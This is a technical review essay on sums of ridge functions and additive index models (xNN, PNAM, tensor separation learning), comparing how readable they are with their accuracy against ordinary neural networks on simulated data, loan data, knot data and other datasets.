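Because the axes are random, the lines are very likely to remain distinct in the first two coordinates. A pair of values away from zero can then match at most one line, so the algorithm follows at most one candidate from each pair. With ten inputs and 100 grid values per coordinate, a full search would cover 100¹⁰ points, or 100 billion billion. The stepwise search makes at most 100² · 8 · 100 tests, or 8 million.

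Each test estimates Fourier weight from pairs of queries. Apart from a damping factor, the algorithm averages

cos(y·Δ) · f(x − Δ/2) · f(x + Δ/2)

over random points x and random separations Δ. If f contains a wave with frequency vector y, its values at two points tend to rise and fall together in step with cos(y·Δ), and the average is positive. For f = cos(3x₁), it is about ¼ at y = (3, 0) and close to zero for frequency vectors well away from (3, 0) and (−3, 0). To test only the first three coordinates, the algorithm separates the points only along the first three axes.

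Once it has the directions, the algorithm estimates the Fourier transform along each line and reverses it to obtain the profile.

### What the guarantee covers

Liu assumes that no profile is ever steeper than a limit L and that no two directions are almost parallel. With high probability, the algorithm then reproduces the function to within a chosen error ε at every point up to a chosen distance R from zero. It also finds, up to sign and a small error, every direction whose profile differs from every straight line by at least ε within that distance. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of terms, L, R, 1/ε and the reciprocal of the smallest allowed angle. The theorem doesn't specify the powers, and the paper is purely theoretical, so we don't know whether the algorithm is fast enough for models of a useful size.

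Choosing the queries is essential. Liu cites evidence that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn such sums in general from randomly drawn examples. The difficulty arises even for a single ridge function with an arbitrary profile, and for sums of many ridge functions with the same fixed profile, such as ReLU.

Only straight lines remain ambiguous because the profiles' steepness is limited. By Buhmann and Pinkus's theorem, two sums for the same function can disagree about a direction only if its profile is a polynomial, and a polynomial with limited slope on the whole number line must be a straight line. A parabola's slope grows without limit, so the guarantee doesn't cover x₁x₂. But a network's profile could follow a parabola between −1 and 1 and straighten out further away, and the algorithm could then identify its direction by querying distant points. If real inputs never reach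 those points, the choice between different pairs of parabolas would depend entirely on how the network extrapolates.

A more serious restriction for surrogates is that the model must already be almost exactly a sum of ridge functions. It can deviate from one by at most 1/N, where N is a polynomial in the same quantities as the running time. Even if N were only the number of inputs times the number of terms divided by ε, a model with 100 inputs, 200 terms and a target error of 0.01 could deviate by no more than one part in two million. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 or 0.99 deviates from its model by far more than this. The theorem is about recovering an existing sum, whereas distillation looks for a useful approximation to a model with some other structure.

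Liu's main interest is in the features inside trained networks. Many researchers assume that a network represents a concept, such as a colour or a language, as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer produces. A layer may represent more concepts than it has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Liu argues that superposition alone does not prevent the individual concepts from being recovered, though some see it as a fundamental obstacle. In two dimensions, the three linear terms x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ add up to 2x₁ + 2x₂, and nobody could recover the terms from that total. But sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) + sin(x₁ + x₂) has three separate lines in its Fourier transform, so its three directions are identifiable.

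This is a good reason not to treat superposition as hopeless, but it applies only if the output is a sum of separate responses to the features. Liu states this condition but does not show that trained networks meet it. In a deep network, later layers can make the response to one feature depend on another, as in exp(x₁x₂), which no finite sum of ridge functions matches exactly.

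## Whether the decomposition helps a person understand the function

Even if the fitted directions and profiles are exactly right, a person may not be able to learn much about the function from them. Friedman and Stuetzle described projection pursuit regression as a method that "lends itself to graphical interpretation", and most later work on additive index models relies on the same idea. The argument behind it has four premises:

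1. A reader can see each part whole in one plot.
2. Because the parts add up, a reader can study them separately.
3. The weights in each direction mean something to the reader.
4. There are only a few parts.

If all four are true, a reader can learn the whole function by looking at a few plots in turn.

### One plot for each part

The claim about plots is the safest of the four. A curve and a list of weights define a ridge function completely, however many inputs it has, but a reader needs to see both. When Vaughan and colleagues fitted an xNN to exp(x₁) · sin(x₂), one subnetwork had small non-zero weights on the irrelevant input x₃. Its curve was flat at zero, so x₃ had no effect on the prediction. Someone who looked only at the bar chart of weights would have thought x₃ mattered.

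The curve also has to be simple enough to understand. Phan and colleagues found that subnetworks with the ReLU activation often fit the data slightly better than subnetworks with SiLU, a smooth activation. They still used SiLU because the ReLU curves were less smooth and needed more complicated formulas.

### Reading the parts separately

To see the effect of changing one input in a generalized additive model, a reader needs to look at only one curve. In a sum of ridge functions, the reader needs to look at every curve whose direction includes that input. For a small change, the effect per unit of input is the sum of these curves' slopes, each multiplied by the input's weight in that curve's direction.

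A reader needs both profiles in x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² to tell how changing x₁ affects the output. At (3, 2), the slopes of the two profiles are 2.5 and −0.5, so raising x₁ slightly raises the output at a rate of 2. At (3, −2), the slopes are 0.5 and −2.5, so the same change lowers the output at a rate of 2.

Phan and colleagues therefore concede that the PNAM lacks "local interpretability", because a reader can't tell from one of its curves alone how much a particular input contributes. They reply that the usual alternative, an ordinary network with a separate method for explaining its predictions, still leaves the network a black box. They concede slightly more than they need to, since a program can calculate the effect of a small change exactly for any case. The PNAM can't provide a single curve for each input that holds in every case, but neither can any other model with interactions.

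Vaughan and colleagues try to provide such a curve with their conditional effect plots, which hold all the other inputs at zero. In the simulation with the term 0.5x₃x₄, the plots for x₃ and x₄ are flat although both inputs matter, because the two parabolas that represent the term cancel when either input is zero:

0.5x₃x₄ = ⅛(x₃ + x₄)² − ⅛(x₃ − x₄)².

The plots include a dotted line for each subnetwork, so a careful reader who saw two dotted parabolas opening in opposite directions would notice that something is cancelling out.

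Reading the two parabolas together solves this. They add up to 0.5x₃ at x₄ = 1 and to −0.5x₃ at x₄ = −1, so the effect of x₃ is a straight line whose slope depends on x₄. This is easy to understand, but the reader has to know which two parts to combine and can no longer study them separately.

Scores that summarise an input's effect can hide interactions in the same way. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, point out that an input's SHAP value can be zero because its own effect cancels its share of an interaction. For example, suppose a model computes x₁ + x₁x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero. The SHAP value of x₁ is then x₁ + ½x₁x₂. At (1, −2) this is zero, but raising x₁ by one unit lowers the output by one.

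Cancellation is worse when directions are nearly parallel. At (1, 1), the two terms of 25(x₁ + 0.01x₂)² − 25(x₁ − 0.01x₂)² are about 25.5 and −24.5, but the prediction is only 1. Yang and colleagues argue that a reader can easily attribute effects to separate ridge functions only if the functions are independent, and that independence is harder to achieve with more functions. They use perpendicular directions, which rules out this pair but doesn't guarantee independence.

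Removing the correlation isn't always enough either. Zhang and colleagues fitted neural additive models to

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂,

where both inputs have a standard normal distribution and a correlation of 0.9. They penalised correlation between the two fitted curves. A stronger penalty made the curves less correlated, but the curves still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, and it remained hard to tell what each input contributed.

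Free directions work much better here. The smaller of two numbers is half their total minus half the gap between them, so the function equals

0.4(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|.

The total and the difference of these inputs are independent, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The term in the total accounts for 97% of the function's variance, and the term in the difference accounts for the other 3%. A reader can say in one sentence that the function rises with the total and falls as the two inputs move apart. So reading each term separately can work better with freely chosen weighted sums than with raw inputs, provided that the sums are close to independent.

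### What the weights mean

That description is clear because "total" and "gap" are familiar ideas. Most weighted sums are not. Suppose that a credit model uses

0.6 · age + 0.5 · income − 0.6 · debt,

with each input measured in standard deviations from its average. This quantity has no unit and no name, and few people would have any intuition about what it means for it to rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

A reader can still use the weights to work out how much of one input offsets a change in another. If the standard deviations are 15 years for age and $12,000 for debt, the weights imply that being 15 years older offsets $12,000 of extra debt. A loan officer could judge whether that is reasonable. But this trade-off applies only within one term. If a second term weights age and debt differently, the overall trade-off depends on where the applicant falls on both curves.

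According to Yang and colleagues, the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, treats additive index models as generally not interpretable. Friedman co-invented projection pursuit regression, so he knew the method well. Yang and colleagues agree about the unconstrained model but argue that constraints can make it readable. By their standard, the 2018 xNN was only partly explainable, because its penalties encouraged sparse weights but it had no constraints to keep its directions distinct or its curves smooth.

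This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Neither sparse weights nor perpendicular directions give a weighted sum a meaning, and the paper's loan example doesn't test the point because each of its terms used a single input.

An older approach is to simplify the weights. The Stanford thesis *Interpretable Projection Pursuit* (1989) modified projection pursuit to give up some accuracy for simpler directions, and measured interpretability by the simplicity of their coefficients. Friedman and Stuetzle had already simplified a direction in words when they described weights of −0.83 on wind speed and 0.55 on temperature as "temperature minus wind speed". Using equal and opposite weights, and dropping the small weight on wind direction, would rotate the projection direction by about 13°. An analyst can check whether this matters by refitting the curve and seeing how much the predictions change.

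Phan and colleagues offer their ranking of the inputs by average absolute weight as another aid. In the version of their knot problem with 14 classes, they tested the ranking by keeping the weights of the highest-ranked inputs and setting the others to zero:

| Inputs kept | Knots classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Top input | 55.1% |
| Top two | 74.2% |
| Most common top three | 78.1% |
| All 17 | 93.6% |

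The ranking finds inputs that matter, since three of the 17 are enough to classify most knots correctly. But someone who studied only those three would miss what the model needs to classify another 15% of the knots.

Different rankings can also contain the same information. The imaginary part of a quantity called the meridional translation came third in seven of ten runs, and the cusp volume came third in one other. The cusp volume is the product of that imaginary part and the longitudinal translation, which came second every time, so anyone who knows the second-ranked input can calculate either of these third-ranked inputs from the other.

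Phan and colleagues describe the ranking as a proxy for importance rather than a guaranteed property of the model. They also warn that a large weight doesn't show that an input causes the outcome, especially when the inputs are highly correlated. For example, a loan officer who reads "15 years of age offsets $12,000 of debt" learns how the model scores applicants but can't infer what would happen if an applicant paid off the debt.

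### How many parts there are

A sum of 200 ridge functions would be unreadable even if every curve and direction were simple. Vaughan and colleagues suggest that an xNN may be easier to understand than the true process if that process is very complicated. This can only be right if the xNN has few terms. The xNN for exp(x₁) · sin(x₂) had only two terms, but it was not obviously easier to understand than the formula, which is shorter than any description of the xNN's curves and weights.

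The number of plots depends on how the inputs interact. If ten inputs each have their own curve and one pair also has a product term, a pairwise model needs ten curves and one heat map, and every axis is a raw input. A sum of ridge functions needs up to twelve curves, and the reader has to combine two of them to see the interaction. Phan and colleagues concede that a pairwise model is easier to interpret in cases like this. If the output instead depends on the square of the total of ten inputs, one ridge function replaces ten curves and 45 heat maps.

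### Products instead of sums

Liu and Hiabu argue that additive explanations are unsuitable when interactions are strong. They propose Tensor Separation Learning, a model that adds up products of curves. Each curve depends on one raw input, so there are no weighted sums to interpret.

They illustrate the problem with the function

x₁²x₂(1 + x₃),

where the inputs are independent and x₃ averages −1. The average of 1 + x₃ is therefore zero. If we plot the average output against x₁, the plot is flat, although x₁ has a strong effect in almost every individual case. As a product, the function takes just three curves: a parabola for x₁ and straight lines for x₂ and x₃. To write it as a sum of ridge functions, let u = 1 + x₃. It then equals

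An exact decomposition into ridge functions can be harder to understand than the original function. For example, the product x₁²x₂u equals the sum of six ridge functions (1/192)[(2x₁ + x₂ + u)⁴ − (2x₁ + x₂ − u)⁴ − (2x₁ − x₂ + u)⁴ + (2x₁ − x₂ − u)⁴ − 2(x₂ + u)⁴ + 2(x₂ − u)⁴]. A reader can see from the product that the function is zero whenever any of its variables is zero. To see this from the sum, the reader has to work out how the terms cancel.

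At x₁ = x₂ = u = 1, the bracket is 256 − 16 − 16 + 0 − 32 + 0 = 192, so the result is 1. Few readers would recognise the original function from these six curves.

For other functions, ridge functions have an equally strong advantage. The gap |x₁ − x₂| is a single ridge function, but no finite sum of products equals it. Suppose both inputs range over the whole numbers from 1 to n, and we write the gaps in an n-by-n table. No row of this table is a linear combination of the others, but if a table built from R products has more than R rows, at least one row must be. Since n can be as large as we like, no finite R is enough.

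The next table gives the number of terms each form needs to represent a function exactly. A pairwise model in the table may use curves in one input and surfaces in two inputs.

| Function | Ridge functions | Pairwise model | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 1 surface | 1 |
| exp(x₁) · sin(x₂) | no finite number | 1 surface | 1 |
| \|x₁ − x₂\| | 1 | 1 surface | no finite number |
| exp(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | 1 | impossible | 1 |
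| x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) | 6 are enough | impossible | 1 |

Liu and Hiabu restrict the curves in their model to positive values, so raising one factor in a product always makes that product larger. Without this restriction, a reader can't tell from one positive factor whether the product is positive, because another factor may be negative. To allow negative predictions, each stage of the model subtracts one positive product from another.

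They then rewrite each stage as

2 · b₀b₁(x₁) … b_N(x_N) · sinh(d₀ + d₁(x₁) + … + d_N(x_N)),

where sinh is a rising curve that passes through zero. The positive factors b set the scale of the stage, so a factor close to zero switches it off. The d curves add up, and their total determines whether the stage raises or lowers the prediction. For x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), the fitted factor b₁ had the expected parabolic shape even though the plot of average outputs was flat.

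The restriction has a cost. If both inputs can be negative, one stage cannot represent x₁x₂. For inputs between −1 and 1, two stages can, because x₁x₂ equals

(1 + ½x₁)(1 + ½x₂) + (1 − ½x₁)(1 − ½x₂) − (1 + ½x₁)(1 − ½x₂) − (1 − ½x₁)(1 + ½x₂).

A reader now has to combine four products, two of them with minus signs, which is no easier than combining two parabolas.

Stages can also cancel one another in real applications. In a model of Californian house prices, the first stage had high values at the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco and at the latitude of the Bay Area. Multiplying these curves also gave high prices in the inland desert, where the longitude of Los Angeles crosses the latitude of the Bay Area. The second stage subtracted this error. Someone who read only the first stage would think the model predicted expensive houses in the desert.

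Products are not unique either. If the data lie only in two opposite corners of a square, we can double the curve for x₁ and halve the curve for x₂ in one corner without changing any prediction for the data. Liu and Hiabu call this ambiguity their model's main limitation. They also report that additive models with pairwise terms remain the stronger readable choice for largely additive problems. Their experiments did not include sums of ridge functions, so the choice between the two forms rests on arguments like those above.

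### Questions about a single decision

Someone refused a loan usually wants to know why, and the plots may not show the reason. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions about generalized additive models. One question is whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason, meaning the decision would stay the same whatever values the other inputs took.

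With curves in the raw inputs, this can be simple. Suppose that a lender approves a loan if three curves add up to at least zero:

| | Income | Age | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant's value | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Lowest value of the curve | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The applicant's total is 3.5, so the lender approves. If we fix the income and set the other curves to their lowest values, the total is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, which is still enough for approval. Income alone is therefore a sufficient reason. Fixing only the age gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, so age alone is not sufficient.

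The calculation requires the lowest value of each curve. Bassan and colleagues show that the calculation is fast when every input has a short list of possible values, whatever kind of model produces the curves. It is also fast for splines with continuous inputs. For neural subnetworks with continuous inputs, it is intractable in the worst case, because finding the lowest point of a neural network's curve can be very hard. This worst case should rarely matter to someone who can see that a curve is smooth and read its lowest point from the plot.

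A person can't rely on minimizing each term of a sum of ridge functions separately, because the terms share inputs and may not be able to reach their lowest values at the same time. Also, when income appears in several weighted sums, fixing it doesn't fix the value of any term, because the other inputs in each sum can still change.

Even when every part of a sum is simple, finding the sum's maximum can be hard. Suppose each input is 0 or 1 and assigns one person to one of two teams. For every pair of friends i and j, add the term (x_i − x_j)². The term is 1 if the friends are on different teams and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the friendships between the teams. Each term is a parabola with only two non-zero weights, but finding the largest possible total is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. A reader could understand every term and still be unable to tell whether the total can exceed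 50.

A single ridge function can be difficult too. Bassan and colleagues prove that calculating SHAP values is intractable for additive models that classify cases by comparing a sum with a threshold, even if each input has only a few possible values. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, each input's curve has only two points, so a straight line fits it exactly. The classifier is then a weighted sum followed by a step, which is a single ridge function. One plot and one bar chart can show its whole definition, but no known method calculates its SHAP values efficiently in every case.

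These results concern the worst case for large models. With only ten yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try every combination. For larger additive models, Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing continuous inputs into a few ranges and rounding the model's coefficients, which can each make hard calculations feasible. Rounding the weights would help with the single ridge function above, but there is no reason to expect it to solve the max-cut example, whose weights are already all 1 or −1.

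### Tests with people

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) measured visual properties of 144 plots of curves from generalized additive models and compared these with the mental effort that 57 participants felt the plots required. A simple model based on the number of kinks in a curve could predict this effort. Analysts could therefore estimate how demanding a plot is without asking users.

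The result supports the use of smooth profiles, including the roughness penalty in the 2019 xNN. But it concerns perceived effort, and people can find a plot easy and still misread it. The plots also showed curves in raw inputs, so participants did not have to interpret a list of weights, calculate a weighted sum or combine two curves that cancel, the tasks that make sums of ridge functions difficult.

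This study did not test sums of ridge functions, and it is unclear whether any other study has. Vaughan et al., Yang et al. and Phan et al. present their models as readable, but they evaluated them with simulations and datasets and report no experiments with readers. Their claims that people can understand these models therefore rest on their own reading of the plots, often when they already knew the true formula.

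Zhang and colleagues argue that the right test of interpretability depends on the purpose. Someone who automates decisions may mainly need a model that behaves predictably, while a scientist wants to learn about the data. To test a sum of ridge functions, an experiment could show some participants the two parabolas and bar charts for x₁x₂ and show others a heat map of the same function. Both groups would then predict how the output changes when x₁ rises, first with x₂ positive and then with x₂ negative.

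## Accuracy compared with deep networks

Sums of ridge functions have matched the accuracy of ordinary neural networks in several experiments and exceeded it in a few. These results mean less if the researchers trained the competing networks poorly, or if the sum needed many ridge functions, since a long sum is hard to read.

### Simulations with known noise

Yang and colleagues tested the xNN on six simulated functions of ten correlated inputs. They added noise with a variance of 1, measured the squared error on 10,000 new observations and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 1, so the table gives the error minus 1. "Constrained" is the 2019 xNN with perpendicular directions, "free" is the 2018 version without that requirement, and "network" is an ordinary network with two hidden layers.

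| True function | Constrained, n = 1,000 | Free, n = 1,000 | Network, n = 1,000 | Constrained, n = 10,000 | Free, n = 10,000 | Network, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four perpendicular ridge functions | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.232 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Three ridge functions, not quite perpendicular | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.134 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| exp(2 tanh(x₁x₂ + 2x₃x₄)) | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
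| A power of x₁x₂ times a square root | 0.095 | 0.135 | 0.220 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| A line plus a ratio | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.069 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| A sine times an exponential | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

When the true function was a sum of four ridge functions and there were 1,000 observations, the network's excess error was 2.7 times that of the constrained xNN. This case suits the xNN best, but the free xNN also did well on the four functions that are not sums of ridge functions. Over the whole table, the free xNN beat the network in ten of the twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in one.

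The last two rows show how requiring perpendicular directions can increase error. In the fifth function's ratio, the numerator depends on x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ and the denominator on x₃ + x₅ − x₄ − x₆. These two directions are perpendicular, but adding one curve along each cannot produce a quotient. A free sum can also use directions that combine the two, whereas a constrained sum cannot, because the plane they span contains at most two mutually perpendicular directions. On the sine times an exponential, the constraint raised the excess error from 0.003 to 0.027 with 10,000 observations, more than twice the network's 0.012.

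Chance variation in the test noise alone can shift an average in the table by about 0.004, even if every repetition used a new test set, so the smallest numbers are imprecise. For one function, the free xNN's average error was higher with 10,000 observations than with 5,000. Differences between models are more reliable than the individual averages if the models shared the same test points, but an excess of 0.000 still doesn't mean that the free xNN was perfect.

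Yang and colleagues also set up the models in a way that favoured the xNN. They used a validation set to tune the xNN's two sparsity penalties, but they fixed the ordinary network's hidden layers at 100 and 60 units and used the validation set only to decide when to stop training it. That network has about 7,200 parameters, against about 1,000 for an xNN with ten subnetworks. Only 800 of the 1,000 observations were available for training, so a smaller or more strongly penalised network might well have done better. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had larger errors than both xNNs in every row, but their trees were limited to eight levels. The comparison did not include boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

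### How fast deep networks can learn these sums

*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fang and Cheng, 2022) proves that a deep network doesn't need far more observations than an xNN to learn a sum of ridge functions, at least as the number of observations grows. This holds even though the xNN has the right form from the start, while the deep network has to learn that form from the data.

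They study convolutional networks, in which each layer slides a short list of weights along its inputs. In their construction, the convolutional layers build up the weighted sums w_k·x layer by layer, and one fully connected layer then forms the profiles. With five ridge functions, ten inputs and lists of five weights, the construction needs about a dozen convolutional layers. The depth grows in proportion to the number of ridge functions.

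A short calculation explains the rate. Suppose that the steepness of every profile is limited and that the network uses about P adjustable numbers to form the profiles. Fang and Cheng's approximation result then gives an error of order 1/P, or 1/P² when squared. Estimating P numbers from n noisy observations adds a squared error of order P/n, apart from logarithmic factors. A larger P reduces the first error and increases the second. They balance when P is about n^(1/3), and the total is then of order

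n^(−2/3).

This is the usual rate for estimating a single curve in one variable, and the number of inputs affects only the constant factor. Fang and Cheng also prove a lower bound, so no method can improve on the network's rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

For a general function of N inputs with limited steepness, the error usually shrinks at the rate n^(−2/(N+2)), where n is the number of observations. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 64 times as many observations. For a sum of ridge functions, it takes 2.8 times as many, whether the analyst fits an xNN or a suitable deep network.

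The theorem assumes that the number of ridge functions is fixed and that training finds the best possible fit. The constant can also matter a great deal when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues' first simulation is consistent with this, since the constrained xNN's built-in form helped most when there was little data. As the number of observations rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the network's excess error fell from 0.232 to 0.023, and its disadvantage against the xNN shrank from 0.146 to 0.019.

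Convolutional networks seem to have a smaller advantage over the penalised method of Ruan and Yuan than Fang and Cheng suggest. Both reach optimal rates, but Fang and Cheng consider the networks more automatic because the penalised method needs a penalty that suits the smoothness of the profiles. The best P in the calculation above also depends on smoothness, so an analyst who doesn't know the smoothness still has to choose the size of the network by trial and error. Fang and Cheng also note that an ordinary network with two fully connected layers can approximate these functions equally fast, so convolution isn't essential.

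### Networks that learn a few weighted sums

*Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Tan, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents DeepIn, a model that is less restricted than the xNN but more restricted than an ordinary deep network. DeepIn calculates weighted sums of the inputs and passes them all to one deep network, which makes it a multi-index model. Training starts with as many weighted sums as inputs and penalises the weights of each sum as a group, so that unnecessary sums disappear. A second penalty removes unnecessary inputs in the same way.

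The error bound for DeepIn depends on r, the number of weighted sums that remain. If the deep network has to learn a function of limited steepness, the error bound shrinks at a rate of about n^(−2/(r+2)), where n is the number of observations. With three weighted sums, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many observations, compared with 2.8 times for a sum of ridge functions and 64 times for a general function of ten inputs. Requiring the function to be a sum of curves therefore reduces the number of observations needed when the true function has that form. When it doesn't, DeepIn can still represent the interactions between the weighted sums.

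Tan and colleagues report that DeepIn's prediction error is 30% lower than existing methods' on ADNI, a dataset from Alzheimer's disease research, and 20% lower on BlogFeedback, a dataset about blog posts. The existing methods they name, DFS, LassoNet and GCRNet, select raw inputs for a deep network. These gains suggest that learning weighted sums can be better than only choosing inputs. They provide little evidence about additive index models, because DeepIn's deep network can combine the weighted sums in any way.

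### Loans, bicycles and particle collisions

Real data rarely come from an exact sum of ridge functions. In their LendingClub example, Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen approved application higher than a randomly chosen declined one. An ordinary network did best, logistic regression did worst, and the xNNs and the random forest were fairly close together in between. Because each term in the constrained xNN ended up using only one raw input, its result supports generalized additive models as much as it supports the xNN.

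In 2020, Chen and colleagues compared AxNN with a wider range of competitors, including XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. In the boosting version of AxNN, each new network learns what the earlier ones left unexplained. In the stacking version, each network in a stage learns the same target, and the ensemble weights their predictions. The table shows the results on three real datasets. R² is the share of variance explained, and higher is better for every number in the table.

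| Task | Observations | Measure | AxNN, boosting | AxNN, stacking | Random forest | XGBoost | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 17,379 | R² | 0.916 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.867 |
| Home mortgages | 1,000,000 | AUC | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.852 | 0.846 |
| Higgs boson collisions | 818,238 | AUC | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.910 |

AxNN clearly beat the ordinary network only on the bicycle data, where two tree-based methods also beat the network by a wide margin. The most likely explanation is that the network did unusually badly there. On the mortgage data, the differences are about as large as the standard errors. On the Higgs data, which have the most inputs, XGBoost did best, and the ordinary network beat both versions of AxNN.

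AxNN looked stronger on four artificial functions of ten inputs, with 200,000 noise-free observations of each, and its stacking version had the lowest error on all four. The largest gap was on a polynomial with products of up to four inputs, where the stacking version's squared error was 0.0011, compared with 0.0115 for XGBoost and 0.0197 for the ordinary network. Every polynomial is a finite sum of ridge functions, so this test suited AxNN. After Chen and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25, the stacking version still led on three functions and tied with the network on the fourth.

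This experiment used an ordinary network with tuned settings, which makes it a fairer test than the one with a network of fixed size. But it compared AxNN, which is an ensemble, with a single network. Averaging several networks usually improves predictions whatever their form, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of ridge functions from the benefit of averaging. The paper also reports standard errors without giving the number of repetitions. Where that number should be, there is only a drafting note to "say something here about replications and std errors".

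### Sorting knots into classes

The most informative recent comparison, by Phan and colleagues, uses 243,746 mathematical knots. The models predict each knot's signature from 17 geometric measurements. The signature is a whole number that stays the same when you bend or stretch the knot, and it takes 14 values in these data. Phan and colleagues trained each model ten times and tested it on a fifth of the knots. All the models used hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the additive models had one such network for each raw input or direction.

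| Model | Accuracy | Number of curves |
|---|---|---|
| Curves in the 17 raw inputs | 92.4% | 238 |
| PNAM with 8 directions | 93.6% | 112 |
| PNAM with 17 directions | 95.0% | 238 |
| PNAM with 64 directions | 95.9% | 896 |
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | none to read |

The PNAM with 64 directions and the ordinary network are effectively tied, since the accuracy of each varied by about 0.1 points between runs. But this PNAM has 896 curves, one for each class and direction. The version with eight directions is shorter and slightly more accurate than the model with curves in the raw inputs, but it closes only about a third of the accuracy gap between that model and the ordinary network. Giving each subnetwork sines and cosines of its weighted sum as inputs raised this version's accuracy to 94.3% but made its curves more complicated.

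In a separate test, Phan and colleagues kept 17 subnetworks of the same size and changed only the directions. Random directions that stayed fixed during training gave 88.8%, raw inputs gave 92.4%, and learned directions gave 95.0%, or 95.3% without the penalties. Since random mixtures did worse than raw inputs, the improvement must come from learning which mixtures to use.

The ordinary network was also much smaller. Using a rough formula based on the widest layer, Phan and colleagues estimate that it had 12,000 parameters and the largest PNAM had 790,000, a ratio of 66 to 1. Counting the weights and shifts in the layers they describe gives about 3,700 and 172,000, or about 47 to 1. The additive form was no more accurate on these data, despite having many more parameters.

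Ordinary networks looked much worse in an earlier result. The mathematicians and DeepMind researchers who assembled the knot data reached only 78.0% with a network of three hidden layers of 300 units. The paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for every connection, used this figure as a baseline and reported 81.6% for a model with about 200 parameters. Judged by the same baseline, the PNAM would appear to beat ordinary networks by almost 18 points.

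Phan and colleagues found in the old network's code that training stopped the first time a validation check showed no improvement. Validation results fluctuate during training, so one bad check could end it far too soon. Their own network had fewer and smaller layers, trained for 50 full passes over the data and reached 95.8%. The old network therefore cannot have failed because it was too small, and stopping too early is the most plausible explanation. Retraining it with a rule that allows several checks without improvement would settle the matter, but Phan and colleagues don't report doing so.

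The PNAM does have an advantage when an analyst wants to discard inputs. With only its three highest-ranked inputs, the version with eight directions reached 78.1%, about the same as the old network with all 17. Phan and colleagues ran the same test on an ordinary network, after adding a penalty that encourages its first layer to use fewer inputs. With a moderate penalty, the network reached 50.2% on its top three inputs. A much stronger penalty raised this to 75.5% but reduced the accuracy with all inputs to 86.8%. None of these models was retrained after the other inputs were removed, so a model trained from the start on the best three might do better.

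The comparison leaves out boosted trees, although XGBoost had beaten both AxNN and an ordinary network on Chen and colleagues' two largest datasets. It also leaves out tabular foundation models, which are networks trained on many other tables before being applied to a new one.

### Predicting the signature as a number

When a model predicts the signature as a single number instead of choosing among 14 classes, the PNAM needs only one curve per direction. Accuracy is still the share of knots whose signature the model predicts correctly.

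| Model | Accuracy | What a reader has to study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.7% | no separate parts |
| PNAM, 8 directions, no penalties | 91.5% | 8 curves, 136 weights |
| PNAM, 8 directions, moderate penalties | 85.5% | 8 curves, many weights near zero |
| The same after pruning, in one run | about 81% | 2 curves, 6 weights |
| PNAM, 8 directions, strong penalties | 69.9% | 8 curves, very small weights |
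| Curves in the 17 raw inputs | 65.0% | 17 curves |

Free directions improve accuracy far more here than in the classification task. Two curves and six weights predict the signature of about 81% of the knots, while a generalized additive model with 17 curves in the raw inputs predicts it for 65%. This is probably the best example so far of a sum of ridge functions that is both shorter and more accurate than a generalized additive model.

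One reason for the difference between the two tasks may be that a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score. For positive inputs, log x₁ + log x₂ is above zero exactly when x₁x₂ is above 1. A sum of curves in the raw inputs can therefore separate two classes according to a product, even though it cannot reproduce the product. With 14 classes, the raw-input model also has 14 separate sums.

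The table also shows that accuracy falls as the model is made more readable. The eight-direction PNAM without penalties is 3.2 points behind the ordinary network. Moderate penalties lower accuracy by another 6 points, and pruning lowers it by about 4 more. Very strong penalties are a bad choice because they reduce average accuracy below that of the pruned model and make it vary widely between runs. The ordinary network is the better choice for an analyst who needs the last few points of accuracy.

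That network is also faster than the PNAM. One pass over the training data took 2.1 seconds instead of 8.9, and a prediction took 290 nanoseconds instead of 2,100. Replacing the two pruned curves with formulas reduces the prediction time to about 130 nanoseconds, less than the network's.

### Fracture data and handwritten digits

Phan and colleagues also predicted the energies and stress in a simulated piece of boron carbide, a brittle ceramic, as it was pulled until it could bear no more load. The three inputs were the strain and two measures of damage. Over ten runs, the average squared error was

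- 7.1 hundred-thousandths for an ordinary network
- 11.2 for curves in the three raw inputs
- 33.1, 13.4, 8.0 and 6.5 for PNAMs with 3, 8, 16 and 32 directions.

The largest PNAM had the best average, but its lead over the ordinary network was much smaller than the variation between runs. The PNAM with three directions did considerably worse than the model with a curve for each of the three raw inputs. This PNAM can represent everything that model can, so training must have failed to find a good solution.

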